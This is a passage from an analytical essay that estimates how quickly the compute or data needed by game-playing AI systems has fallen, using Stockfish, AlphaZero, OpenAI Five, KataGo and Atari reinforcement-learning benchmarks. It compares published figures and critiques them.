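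*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) describes a second version of the test, which used measured chess speeds for old processors instead of general benchmarks and found a smaller advantage. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while PC engines running on the hardware of their own day reached it around 2006. Stockfish 8 appeared in 2016, so ten years of better software replaced about nine years of better hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months, the compute needed halved every 20 to 27 months. This is a rough figure, because Hippke warns that matching speeds to years could be wrong by "a factor of a few" for much of the period.

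The halving time at the old speeds is similar to or slightly longer than the 19 months from the other replay. But the engines and years differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from adaptation.

The second version also shows why ratings are hard to convert to compute. Halving the number of positions Stockfish 8 could search per move lowered its rating by 14 points at about 17 million positions, but by 335 points near the bottom of the range. The rating differences at the top of the range may be too small. Three doublings, from about 2 million to 17 million positions per move, added only 62 points in total. In a test reported in *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, eight times as much thinking time over roughly the same range added 218 points.

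### Neural evaluation and later versions of Stockfish

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE). A chess engine searches possible continuations and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. Stockfish had calculated these values from chess concepts that experts wrote by hand and tuned through test games. Now the small neural network estimates them instead. Most moves change only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation rather than repeat all of it. This makes the network fast enough to use during the search on an ordinary processor.

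Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points over 60,000 games with equal time on one processor thread, and 89 points over 40,000 longer games on eight threads. Equal time is the right condition because a more elaborate evaluation lets the engine examine fewer positions in the same time, and a comparison at equal numbers of positions would ignore that slowdown. Stockfish 12, the first full release with NNUE, appeared in September 2020. Kaufman (2020), in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!*, estimated that Stockfish 11 would have to run three to four times as fast to match it.

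Stockfish 13 also used NNUE, so this jump is part of the 32× from the replay. Dividing out the jump's factor of three or four leaves 8 to 11× from all other changes over the eight years, which means the compute needed halved every 28 to 32 months. That is close to the 29 months implied by Grace's ratings at 60 points per doubling.

Ratings from a tournament of Stockfish versions 7 to 15 show the same change of pace. *Useful data* reports each version's rating at equal time and the gain from a 20% time advantage, so both numbers are on the same scale. From version 11 to 12, for example, the gain was 174 points when 20% more time was worth about 39. That is equivalent to 4.5 successive increases of 20%, or about 2.3 times the compute. With the release dates in the Computer Chess Index (2026), the tournament gives these approximate halving times:

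| Stockfish versions | Release dates | Elo gain at equal time | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | February 2018 to January 2020 | 89 | 39 months |
| 11 to 12 (NNUE added) | January to September 2020 | 174 | 6 months |
| 12 to 15 | September 2020 to April 2022 | 222 | 10 months |
| 9 to 15 | February 2018 to April 2022 | 485 | 13 months |

Using two other sets of opening positions changes these figures by no more than about two months. The halving times are probably too long, though, because each further 20% of thinking time tends to improve play less than the one before. The calculation gives 2.3× for version 12, compared with Kaufman's 3 to 4×. The games were also very fast, with five seconds per player plus 0.05 seconds per move.

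For later versions, the Stockfish project played Stockfish 17, from September 2024, directly against Stockfish 14, from July 2021, and gave the older version up to eight times as long. Each match had about 36,000 pairs of games. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to draw level, which gives a halving time of 15 months. When the project announced version 17, it likewise told users of version 14 that they could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

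When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, the project estimated the ratio at 16×, which implies a halving time of between 9 and 10 months. The 16× figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 still led by 46 points with one set of openings and 7 with another even when the older engine had eight times as much time. The eightfold result alone implies more than three halvings in 38 months, so the halving time in these games was less than 13 months.

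In answer to Christiano's question, the newer of these two versions is better at both speeds, and its advantage grows with the compute available. Researchers have found a similar dependence on scale in language models. The growing advantage casts doubt on Hippke's assumption that the 32× ratio from very short games would hold in longer ones. If Stockfish 13's advantage over Stockfish 3 also grew with compute, longer games would give a larger ratio and a shorter halving time.

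Between versions 14 and 17, Stockfish gained 113 points at the Computer Chess Index's short time control but only 61 at its long one. When strong engines have more time, they draw more often, which compresses the ratings, and each further doubling of time adds fewer points. A small rating gain can therefore correspond to a large saving in compute.

Search depth is also a poor measure of strength. In one test from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49, which would imply a halving time of about 8 months. At a depth of 30, the ratio was 21, which would imply about 16 months. Newer versions skip more moves that look unpromising, so two versions searching to the same nominal depth do not play equally well.

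Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gave the network information about which pieces were under attack. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 gained up to 44 points over it later that year. In the longer games between versions 14 and 17, increasing Stockfish 14's time from four to eight times the normal amount added about 42 points. If a doubling still adds that much, the time needed to reach the same strength roughly halved between versions 18 and 19, in under a year. This is a rough guess, because the 44 points are a maximum and a doubling may add less to a stronger engine.

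### Training compute

All these halving times count only the compute used for search, not for training the evaluation network. Training compute has probably grown a lot since 2020. The first networks learned from evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's developers say they retrained version 13's network on billions. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions, all rescored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a separate neural chess engine.

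Search compute is the relevant measure for someone who wants to analyse a game, because the developers train the network once and users don't have to repeat that work. If the aim is to estimate the compute needed to create an engine of a given strength, leaving out training makes progress since 2020 look faster than it was, because some of the reduction in search compute came from using more compute in training.

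Handwritten evaluations also took uncounted compute, since Stockfish's volunteers ran huge numbers of test games to tune them. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that would have taken more compute to obtain than the old engine's developers had, or at least to measure its effect. Stockfish's release notes give the number of training positions but not the operations used to produce them or train the networks, so we can't use them to calculate a halving time that includes both search and training.

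## Go and Dota 2: what self-play systems cost to train

The Stockfish halving times cover search compute but not training compute. For Go and Dota 2, researchers have instead compared the training compute of systems that learned by self-play, in which a system produces its own training data by playing against itself.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess, shogi and Go with one method, is a typical self-play system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Before each move, the network guides a search of 800 simulations, each following one line of play. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimate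 closer to the actual result. The network starts from random weights. As it improves, the search gets stronger and the games become better training data.

Almost all the compute goes into playing the games. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes an average of 211 moves per game. At that length, with one network evaluation per simulation, the games took about 3.5 trillion evaluations. The training steps took as much compute as roughly 9 billion evaluations, about 0.25% of the compute used for play. The number of games, the number of simulations per move and the size of the network therefore determine nearly all the compute needed.

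### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, was DeepMind's first Go program to reach superhuman strength without learning from human games. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero reached its level with 8 times less compute about a year later, which gives the halving time of 4 months. Their appendix has the calculation:

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) ≈ 8

The 4.4 is the ratio of AlphaGo Zero's total training compute to AlphaZero's, taken from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The second factor adjusts for strength, since AlphaZero had matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or 56% of its full run.

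AlphaGo Zero had two versions. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, lists a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers) that trained for 3 days on 4.9 million games, and a network of 40 blocks that trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating above 5,000. The larger network played 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared AlphaZero only with the 3-day version, and say they did not reproduce the longer training.

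The published numbers allow a rough count of the operations in each run. The table assumes 211 moves per game and 17 billion operations per evaluation of a 20-block network, or 34 billion for a 40-block network. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.

| Training run | Games | Simulations per move | Network | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 20 blocks | about 330 |
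| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 blocks | about 3,900 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 20 blocks | about 700 |

By this count, AlphaZero used 5.5 times less compute than the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run but twice as much as the 3-day run, so a 4.4× reduction fits only the 40-day run. OpenAI's own total put AlphaGo Zero at about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That total also fits the 40-day run better, since it is a little under half the count for that run and five times the count for the 3-day run.

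So the 8× almost certainly combines the compute of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero with the playing strength of the 3-day one. If both figures come from the 3-day version, AlphaZero needed about 390 petaflop/s-days to match a system that had used 330, so it saved no compute and there is no halving time to calculate. This is an inference, because OpenAI published no worked calculation for either system, but I see no way to get 4.4 from the 3-day run by counting operations.

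That result is less surprising given that DeepMind designed AlphaZero to work across several games, not to save compute. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind had used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each position into eight training examples. It dropped this step for AlphaZero because chess and shogi lack that symmetry.

OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever its numerical precision, and aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3. If the two totals behind the 4.4 were each wrong by a factor of 2 in opposite directions, the saving could be as small as 2×, with a halving time of 12 months, or as large as 32×, with a halving time of 2.4 months. Errors common to both totals would cancel, so the real range is probably narrower.

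*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the 3-day run occupied 6,380 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs in 34 hours. On those figures, AlphaZero matched the 3-day version with nearly 5 times less chip time, even though it performed slightly more operations. If the TPU estimate is right, AlphaZero needed less chip time because its chips were busier, not because it used less training compute.

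The one-year interval also depends on which publication dates are used. The AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in October 2017, the AlphaZero preprint seven weeks later and the journal version in December 2018. An 8× saving gives a halving time of 16 days if measured to the preprint and 4.6 months if measured to the journal version. OpenAI published its figure of 4.4 before the journal version came out, so the figure must be for the preprint's run.

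The fully trained AlphaZero was close in strength to the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It won their match by 60 games to 40, a lead of about 70 Elo points, although the margin of error over 100 games is wide.

### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, OG, on 13 April 2019. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes. Unlike AlphaZero, it chose its actions directly from its network's output, without a tree search. In training, it played 80% of its games against the current version of itself and 20% against older versions.

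After the match, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code, settings and game version. OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the day of the match, and Rerun used 150 ± 5. OpenAI Five therefore used 5.1 times as much compute as Rerun, with a range of 4.6 to 5.7. Hernandez and Brown treat this as two months of progress, which gives their estimate that the compute needed halved every 25 days.

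In the blog version of its analysis, OpenAI gives three months instead. The discrepancy probably comes from Berner and colleagues, who date the end of Rerun to 12 June in their main text (60 days after the match) and to 12 July in an appendix (90 days after). July must be right, because they also write that Rerun took two months, and it started on 18 May. The halving time is then 38 days.

Neither figure is strong evidence of the pace of research, because the baseline is so unusual. OpenAI Five was a single training run that lasted ten months while its developers kept changing the design. They enlarged the network from 43 million parameters to 157 million, gave it new observations and actions, and adapted it to new versions of the game. To avoid starting again each time, they performed what they called surgery more than twenty times, using a set of techniques to transfer the trained network's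 skill to a network with a different shape or different inputs.

Rerun skipped all of that. Much of the 5× difference therefore comes from having to work out how to train the system the first time, and Berner and colleagues stress that they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run. Hernandez and Brown likewise concede that the changing game accounted for some of the extra compute, though they could not determine how much. The surgery may also have limited the first system's skill, since it levelled off below the level Rerun reached.

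The developers had been finding better designs since the first run began on 30 June 2018, 10.6 months before Rerun began. A 5.1× reduction in compute over that period gives a halving time of 4.5 months. Dating the improvement from the match instead would make the halving time shorter still.

Rerun may have needed less compute than OpenAI Five partly because it was trained on fewer machines at once, with smaller batches. OpenAI Five processed up to 2.9 million time steps per update, three times as many as Rerun. In small experiments on early training, Berner and colleagues found that a batch 8 times as large cut the number of updates needed by a factor of only 2.5, so reaching the same skill took about 3 times as much compute. They suspected that this gap shrinks later in training, in which case smaller batches would explain less of Rerun's saving.

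OpenAI Five's compute figures also cover only the learning updates, which made up about 30% of the cost in dollars. Choosing actions during the games accounted for another 30%, running the game for 30%, and overheads for the rest. For AlphaZero, by contrast, choosing moves accounted for nearly all of the cost. Berner and colleagues advise taking OpenAI Five's total "with a large grain of salt" because it leaves out the compute used before they last restarted training from scratch.

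The 5× figure understates the saving at equal strength, because Rerun was much stronger than the final OpenAI Five by the time it stopped training. It was winning over 98% of their games, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of more than 650 points. Rerun must therefore have matched OpenAI Five's strength with less than 150 petaflop/s-days.

Hernandez and Brown warn that rates from a single group over a short period belong to a different regime, and they don't predict whether the gains will continue. They only calculate that a further 3× for Go and 5× for Dota 2 over five years would be enough to beat the rate they found for image recognition.

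OpenAI's blog post suggests why the first repeat of a result tends to take less compute than the original. Creating a new capability usually takes a great deal of compute, and refined versions then become much more efficient. Comparing the record-setting system with a later one captures this early drop but misses the progress that first made the capability possible, which Hernandez and Brown think is usually larger. They guess that scaling up DQN, a 2013 system for Atari games, to the level of the original AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

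### KataGo and the replications of AlphaZero

KataGo is a better test for Go, because its developer worked outside DeepMind and measured the savings in more than one way. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 V100 GPUs for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, a 53-fold reduction.

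Wu also estimated the compute in network evaluations, weighted by network size, to remove differences in hardware and engineering. This again gave a factor of about 50. KataGo was slightly stronger, leading by 69, 81 and 96 Elo points (each plus or minus about 36) in three 400-game matches under different time settings.

ELF reproduced a method that was already public, so it makes sense to count from December 2017, when the AlphaZero preprint appeared. Wu first posted the KataGo paper in February 2019, but the revised version cites work from that May, so the 19-day run may date from the middle of the year. A 50× reduction in compute over 14 to 18 months means the compute needed halved every 2.5 to 3.2 months.

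It is less clear how much of this was algorithmic progress since AlphaZero, because ELF may have been an inefficient copy of it. ELF used 1,600 simulations per move, twice as many as AlphaZero. Against Leela Zero, a replication that volunteers trained over several years, Wu found only about a 10× reduction in compute, which implies a halving time of 4 to 5.5 months. That comparison is rougher because some of Leela Zero's data had been lost, bugs had slowed the first 10 to 15% of its training, and it had learned partly from ELF's games, whose compute Wu did not count. Leela Zero's ratings also benefited from a final network twice as deep as KataGo's, which is one reason Wu calls the 10× estimate conservative.

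The best evidence on the algorithms themselves comes from a set of shorter runs. Wu removed one technique at a time from KataGo, trained for about two days, and estimated how many times longer the weakened version took than the full version to reach the same rating:

| Technique | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some turns, to finish more games | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25× |
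| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs, such as whether a capturing sequence works | 1.55× |

The speedups from the six techniques multiply to 9.1×, a halving time of 4.4 to 5.6 months over the same period. The first four would work in many games and multiply to 3.6×, a halving time of 8 to 10 months. The last two depend on knowledge of Go that AlphaZero's developers had deliberately left out. Wu thinks 9.1× is too low, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. But multiplying the factors assumes that the techniques don't overlap, and Wu did not train a version with all six removed. The remaining factor of about 5 between 9.1× and 50× must come from implementation, infrastructure, the growing benefit of the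 techniques in longer runs and any waste in ELF.

| Comparison | Saving | Halving time | Was strength equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero, as published | 8× | 4 months | Only with the 3-day version |
| The same, with the 3-day version throughout | none | none | Roughly |
| OpenAI Five to Rerun | 5× | 25 or 38 days | No, Rerun was much stronger |
| ELF OpenGo to KataGo | 50× | 2.5 to 3.2 months | Nearly, KataGo was slightly stronger |
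| Leela Zero to KataGo | 10× | 4 to 5.5 months | Roughly, by rating |
| KataGo without and with six techniques | 9× | 4.4 to 5.6 months | Yes, in short runs |

KataGo's later networks can't be used to extend the series. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the newest had trained for over 15,000 V100-equivalent processor-days, against 513 for the original run. They are stronger but took 29 times as much compute, and a saving can't be measured without an older system of the same strength. The same paper describes KataGo's efficiency gain over systems such as ELF as "several orders of magnitude", which overstates a ratio of about 50.

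*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo, from seven years earlier, as its closest practical precedent and borrows its mixture of fast and full searches. But it cautions that the techniques' usefulness depends on the game. Go games are long and each yields only one result to learn from, so finishing more of them is valuable, whereas a chess program may gain more from additional positions searched in depth.

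## Atari: fewer frames for the same score

The halving times for Go and Dota 2 come from comparing pairs of systems, but more data are available for Atari games. Since 2015, many research groups have trained systems on the same Atari games and published training curves, which show how the score rises with the number of frames seen. Dorner used these curves to find how many frames each system needed to reach a given score, and calculated the halving times of 10 to 18 months from those counts.

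The record starts with DQN (deep Q-network), in the version that DeepMind published in February 2015. DQN sees only the pixels on the screen and learns to predict how many points each joystick action will lead to. It holds each action for four frames, stores the results, and after every four actions updates its network on a random sample of stored experience. It trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 926 hours of play. (Dorner's paper prints 38.6 hours, which should be 38.6 days.)

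DQN's first successors kept most of this design. Double DQN corrected a tendency to overestimate the value of actions. Dueling DQN estimated the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action in it. Two more successors followed in 2017. C51 predicted a distribution of future scores instead of an average, and Rainbow combined six such improvements.

### Halving times by target score

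Dorner measured performance by the median human-normalized score over 57 games, and found sufficiently detailed curves for thirteen systems. The target was an earlier system's score. For each publication date, Dorner recorded the fewest frames any system up to then had needed to reach the target, and fitted an exponential trend to those numbers. The paper also gives three alternative fits, one using only the dates on which the record improved and two following the record continuously up to a chosen end date.

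| Target score | Main fit | Record improvements only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 months | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 months | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 months | 14 | 13.8 | 17 |
| C51 | 17.8 months | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The main fits round to 11, 10, 15 and 18 months, a range that includes ImageNet's 16 months. The estimates for the two easier targets are fairly stable. The 18-month estimate for C51 is not stable, because the record at that level changed only once in three years, before a long pause, and the fits differ in how they count the years without progress.

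The target score matters partly because it determines the period covered, since a series can only start once some system has reached the target. The series for DQN's score starts in 2015 and includes the gains from Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51. The series for C51's score starts later and leaves out most of those gains, because the first system to reach that score already had them.

Simulated robots fit Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that harder targets show larger savings, though Atari does not. Dorner also studied continuous control, in which a system moves the joints of a simulated body. When systems received the simulator's exact state as input, the frames needed halved every 5 to 24 months, and in all five tasks the harder target had the shorter halving time. For a one-legged hopper, the halving time was 24 months at 1,000 points and 8 months at 3,000. When systems had to learn from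 pixels, the range was 4 to 9 months, but this is less reliable because the pixel benchmark dates only from 2018 and many of its entrants were designed to need fewer frames. Dorner calculated that if one of these trends continued, a simulated walker would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years.

Published curves are a noisy source because they rarely reach the final score reported in the same paper. DQN's shortfall is the second largest, which makes the starting point look worse and progress look faster. Some systems are also missing. Dorner could not obtain the curve for a version of DeepMind's MuZero that reached a median of 731% within 200 million frames in 2019. Its absence weakens another of the paper's findings, that sample efficiency on the full set of games did not improve after 2018.

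### More frames, and faster ones

The number of frames researchers used rose quickly even as the number needed for a fixed score fell. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, or about 47 years of play, in 2020. That 450-fold increase corresponds to a doubling every 7 months.

MuZero processed 1,900 times as many simulated frames per second as DQN. DQN trained for 9.5 days, while MuZero processed 100 times as many frames in 12 hours, using tens of TPUs.

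Dorner estimates that the best median Atari score doubled every 12 months when systems could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner interprets this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames, and the other half from better algorithms and more compute per frame. Both rates are based on few data points.

### Why frames are not compute

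A system can learn more from each frame by updating its network more often. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) describes this as a frontier between data and compute: the paper treats the number of updates per unit of experience as a dial that moves a system along the frontier. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) gives formulas for methods of DQN's general type. If D is the amount of experience needed for a given score, σ the number of updates per step and N the size of the network, then

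D ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

compute = k × σ × N × D

where the other letters are constants that depend on the task and the score. More updates reduce the second term, but D can never fall below D_min.

In an invented example with a fixed network and the third term ignored, D_min is 100,000 steps, the second term is 300,000 steps at one update per step, and α is 0.5. The system needs 400,000 steps at one update per step. At 16 updates per step, it needs only 175,000 steps but makes seven times as many updates in total. Whenever α is below 1, extra updates reduce the experience needed but increase the compute.

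Retuning an existing algorithm can greatly distort a trend in sample efficiency. Two groups retuned Rainbow for small amounts of data, mainly by updating the network more often, and improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold. Rainbow dates from October 2017 and the first retuned version from June 2019, so comparing the two would give a halving time of about 6 months for the frames needed, without any new algorithm. Dorner reports that one of the retuned versions used 32 times as much compute per sample. If it needed a tenth of the frames, its total compute roughly tripled.

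This problem is smaller for the systems that set Dorner's own trend. Most of them are versions of DQN with a network of the same size, and even Rainbow made one update for every four actions. Compute per frame therefore stayed roughly constant between 2015 and 2018, so the halving time in frames should be close to the halving time in training compute. The halving time in frames is probably somewhat shorter, because several of the improvements need extra operations. If compute per frame doubled over the 40 months from DQN to mid-2018, the 11-month halving time in frames for reaching DQN's score would correspond to 15 months in compute.

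There seems to be no published halving time for the compute needed to train on Atari games. Ho and colleagues, reviewing earlier research on algorithmic progress, also describe Dorner's estimate as a reduction in environment samples.

### Later systems

Comparing newer systems in pairs extends the series. Most of them were tested on Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits training to 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the human tester had.

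EfficientZero was the first algorithm whose median score beat the human tester's within this limit. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues built it on MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search possible futures before acting. MuZero itself reached a median of 23%. The most important of their three changes trains the model's prediction of the next situation to match the network's representation of that situation when it arrives. Without this change, EfficientZero's median falls from 109% to 34%.

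DQN's median score on the same 26 games is 96% after 200 million frames, so EfficientZero slightly exceeded it with 500 times fewer frames. EfficientZero's mean score was slightly lower, at 194% against DQN's 220%. A 500-fold reduction from February 2015 to November 2021 gives a halving time of 9 months. Part of that reduction may come from tuning, since nobody had tuned DQN for small amounts of data. If tuning could have reduced the frames DQN needed tenfold, as it did for Rainbow, the remaining 50-fold reduction gives a halving time of 14 months.

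Compute probably did not fall along with the number of frames. EfficientZero made 120,000 updates on 256 examples each, and it recomputed nearly all its training targets with fresh searches of 50 simulations. If it did this for all six positions in each example, it evaluated its network about 9 billion times. DQN made 12.5 million updates. With the usual 32 examples per update, and counting the backward pass, that equals roughly 1.6 billion evaluations. The networks differ, so the number of operations per evaluation differs too, but a saving seems unlikely.

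The second pair is Agent57 and MEME, both from DeepMind. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first learning system of this kind to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, which took 78 billion frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented MEME, which started from Agent57 and reached the same milestone with 390 million frames. That is a 200-fold reduction in 30 months, or a halving time of 3.9 months.

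That figure depends on the slowest game for each system, because frames are counted until the last game is beaten. Game by game, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average and 35 times fewer at the median, which gives halving times of 5 and 6 months. The smallest saving was 9× in Road Runner and the largest was 721× in Skiing. The target also favours MEME, whose median score was 1,185% after a billion frames, while Agent57 had reached 1,933% after 90 billion. There is therefore no measured saving at Agent57's final median.

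MEME has a deeper network than Agent57 and reuses its experience more, sampling each stored sequence six times on average. Kapturowski and colleagues found that raising this to ten saved few further frames relative to the extra training time. They compare the two systems in frames, so the saving in compute is unknown. It was probably large, because MEME would need 200 times as much compute per frame to cancel the reduction in frames. At the speed they report, collecting 390 million frames takes a little over eight hours per game.

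*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, the best continuation of Dorner's series because its developers also tested it on 55 games. BBF is a descendant of Rainbow with a much larger network and eight updates per action. Unlike EfficientZero, it doesn't plan with a model. To prevent overfitting, its developers partly reset the network at intervals, among other measures. Simply enlarging the network of its predecessor, SR-SPR, made performance collapse.

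The score is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all results. On this measure, BBF roughly matched DQN's final score on the 55 games with 500 times less data, which means the data needed halved every 11 months from February 2015 to May 2023. The same paper also describes the match as two hours of play against DQN's 256, which is only 128 times less and gives a halving time of 14 months. A version of BBF that uses less compute, with two updates per action, passed DQN's final score before 200,000 actions. It therefore needed at least 250 times less data than DQN, a halving time of at most 12 months.

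Schwarzer and colleagues also compared this lower-compute version with Rainbow. Within one million actions, it matched the score Rainbow reached after 20 million. That is a 20-fold reduction in actions over 67 months, or a halving time of 16 months. As in Dorner's data, progress was slower on the harder target.

BBF is unlikely to have used much less compute than DQN, if any less. It made 800,000 updates, a sixteenth as many as DQN, but each layer of its 15-layer network is four times the standard width, which multiplies the operations in most layers by about 16. Its auxiliary predictions add more computation. In the comparison with Rainbow, BBF made 2 million updates to Rainbow's 5 million, so with its larger network it almost certainly used more compute in total.

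| Comparison | Period | Fewer frames | Halving time in frames | Did training compute fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN to EfficientZero, 26 games | 81 months | 500× | 9 months | Probably not |
| DQN to BBF, 55 games | 99 months | 128× to 500× | 11 to 14 months | Little, if at all |
| Rainbow to BBF, 55 games | 67 months | 20× | 16 months | Almost certainly not |
| Agent57 to MEME, all 57 games above human | 30 months | 200× | 4 months | Probably, by an unknown factor |

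One comparison does show a saving in processing time. EfficientZero and BBF reach similar scores with the same number of frames, but EfficientZero takes about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 processor cores (34 GPU-hours), while BBF takes 10 hours on half a GPU and one core (5 GPU-hours). Schwarzer and colleagues report a more cautious figure, a reduction of at least four times. The papers are 18 months apart, so these ratios imply that the compute needed halved every 6.5 to 9 months.

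This is the closest thing to a compute-based rate for recent Atari systems, but it has the weaknesses of any pairwise comparison. GPU-hours also depend on how busy the chips are, and they leave out the 512 processor cores. Frame counts would show no progress between the two systems. Some of the changes that reduced the compute BBF needs also have no effect on frame counts. For example, its developers removed a component that adds random noise to the network. That component had multiplied the operations in each pass by 2.5 without improving the score.

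### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers add little to the series of frame counts because most keep the limit of 400,000 frames and report how far the score rises, rather than how many frames a newer system would need to match an older one's score. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor that also searches before every action, as the state of the art on the benchmark.

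Systems that use the same number of frames can differ widely in compute. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that, on a single consumer GPU, DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours to train per game and DIAMOND took 145 to 150, about 35 times as long. Both systems learn inside a model of the game. The 2025 paper on masked transformers describes a system that performs about as well as DIAMOND and trains more efficiently, an improvement that a frame count would also not show.

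Similar differences appear outside the low-data benchmark. *Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared training time and energy use on ten Atari games. A simple random search over network settings quickly reached good scores in games that give frequent rewards, while DQN and one of its successors needed long training in most games. The paper compares methods on current hardware and doesn't estimate a trend over time.

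The newest extension of BBF uses more compute to reach a higher score. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and averaged their predictions. With two updates per action, the interquartile mean rose from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is the human level, and compute rose 8.11-fold. Computing each copy's training targets requires running all five copies, so the compute for that step grows with the square of the number of copies. A single BBF of about the same total size scored 0.72, lower than the original, and used 14 times the compute.

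Updating more often may raise the score as much with less compute. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that BBF scores 1.045 with its usual eight updates per action, compared with 0.96 for the five-copy system. This takes about four times as many updates as the two-update version. The scores come from different experiments, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their system to benefit from more updates too, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

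### Little data and much data

Dorner's trend seems to fit the later systems well. If the number of frames needed to match DQN's score had kept halving every 10.8 months, it would have fallen about 575-fold by May 2023, close to BBF's 500-fold reduction. But the early systems were designed for 200 million frames and the later ones for 400,000, and an algorithm that is efficient with one budget can be inefficient with the other.

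Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tested seven well-known algorithms with both budgets and found that their ranking changes. With plenty of data, C51 and its successors QR-DQN and IQN, which all predict distributions of future scores, do better than the older dueling network. With 400,000 frames, the dueling network had a median score of 23%, against 9% for C51, 8% for QR-DQN and 5% for IQN. Korkmaz argues that this is because predicting a distribution takes more data than predicting an average. The paper also proves a similar reversal for a simpler class of learning problems, in which a small, inaccurate model does better at first and a larger, more accurate one does better later.

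Many low-data papers had assumed that the algorithm that performs best with plenty of data is also the right baseline when data is scarce. DrQ's developers, who built their system on the dueling network, reported an 82% gain over a retuned Rainbow. Korkmaz found that DrQ gained only 11% over the dueling network, so much of the apparent progress came from the choice of baseline.

Korkmaz ran all the algorithms in the experiment with the settings from the DrQ paper, which may suit the dueling network better than the others. The ranking also depends on the measure, and by mean score the dueling network (29%) was slightly behind C51 (31%) and Double DQN (32%).

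Even so, the result makes it hard to describe Atari progress with a single trend. If the target were a median of 23% on the 26 games, the dueling network from 2016 would still hold the record in mid-2018 among the algorithms Korkmaz tested, so those years would show no progress. But with DQN's score on the full set of games as the target, Dorner's data show steady progress over roughly the same period, much of it from the distributional methods that do poorly with little data.

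Schwarzer and colleagues trained three systems for one million actions, ten times as long as the benchmark allows. SR-SPR's lead over the older SPR had disappeared by the end, so a comparison at 100,000 actions would have overstated the difference between them. BBF stayed clearly ahead of both.

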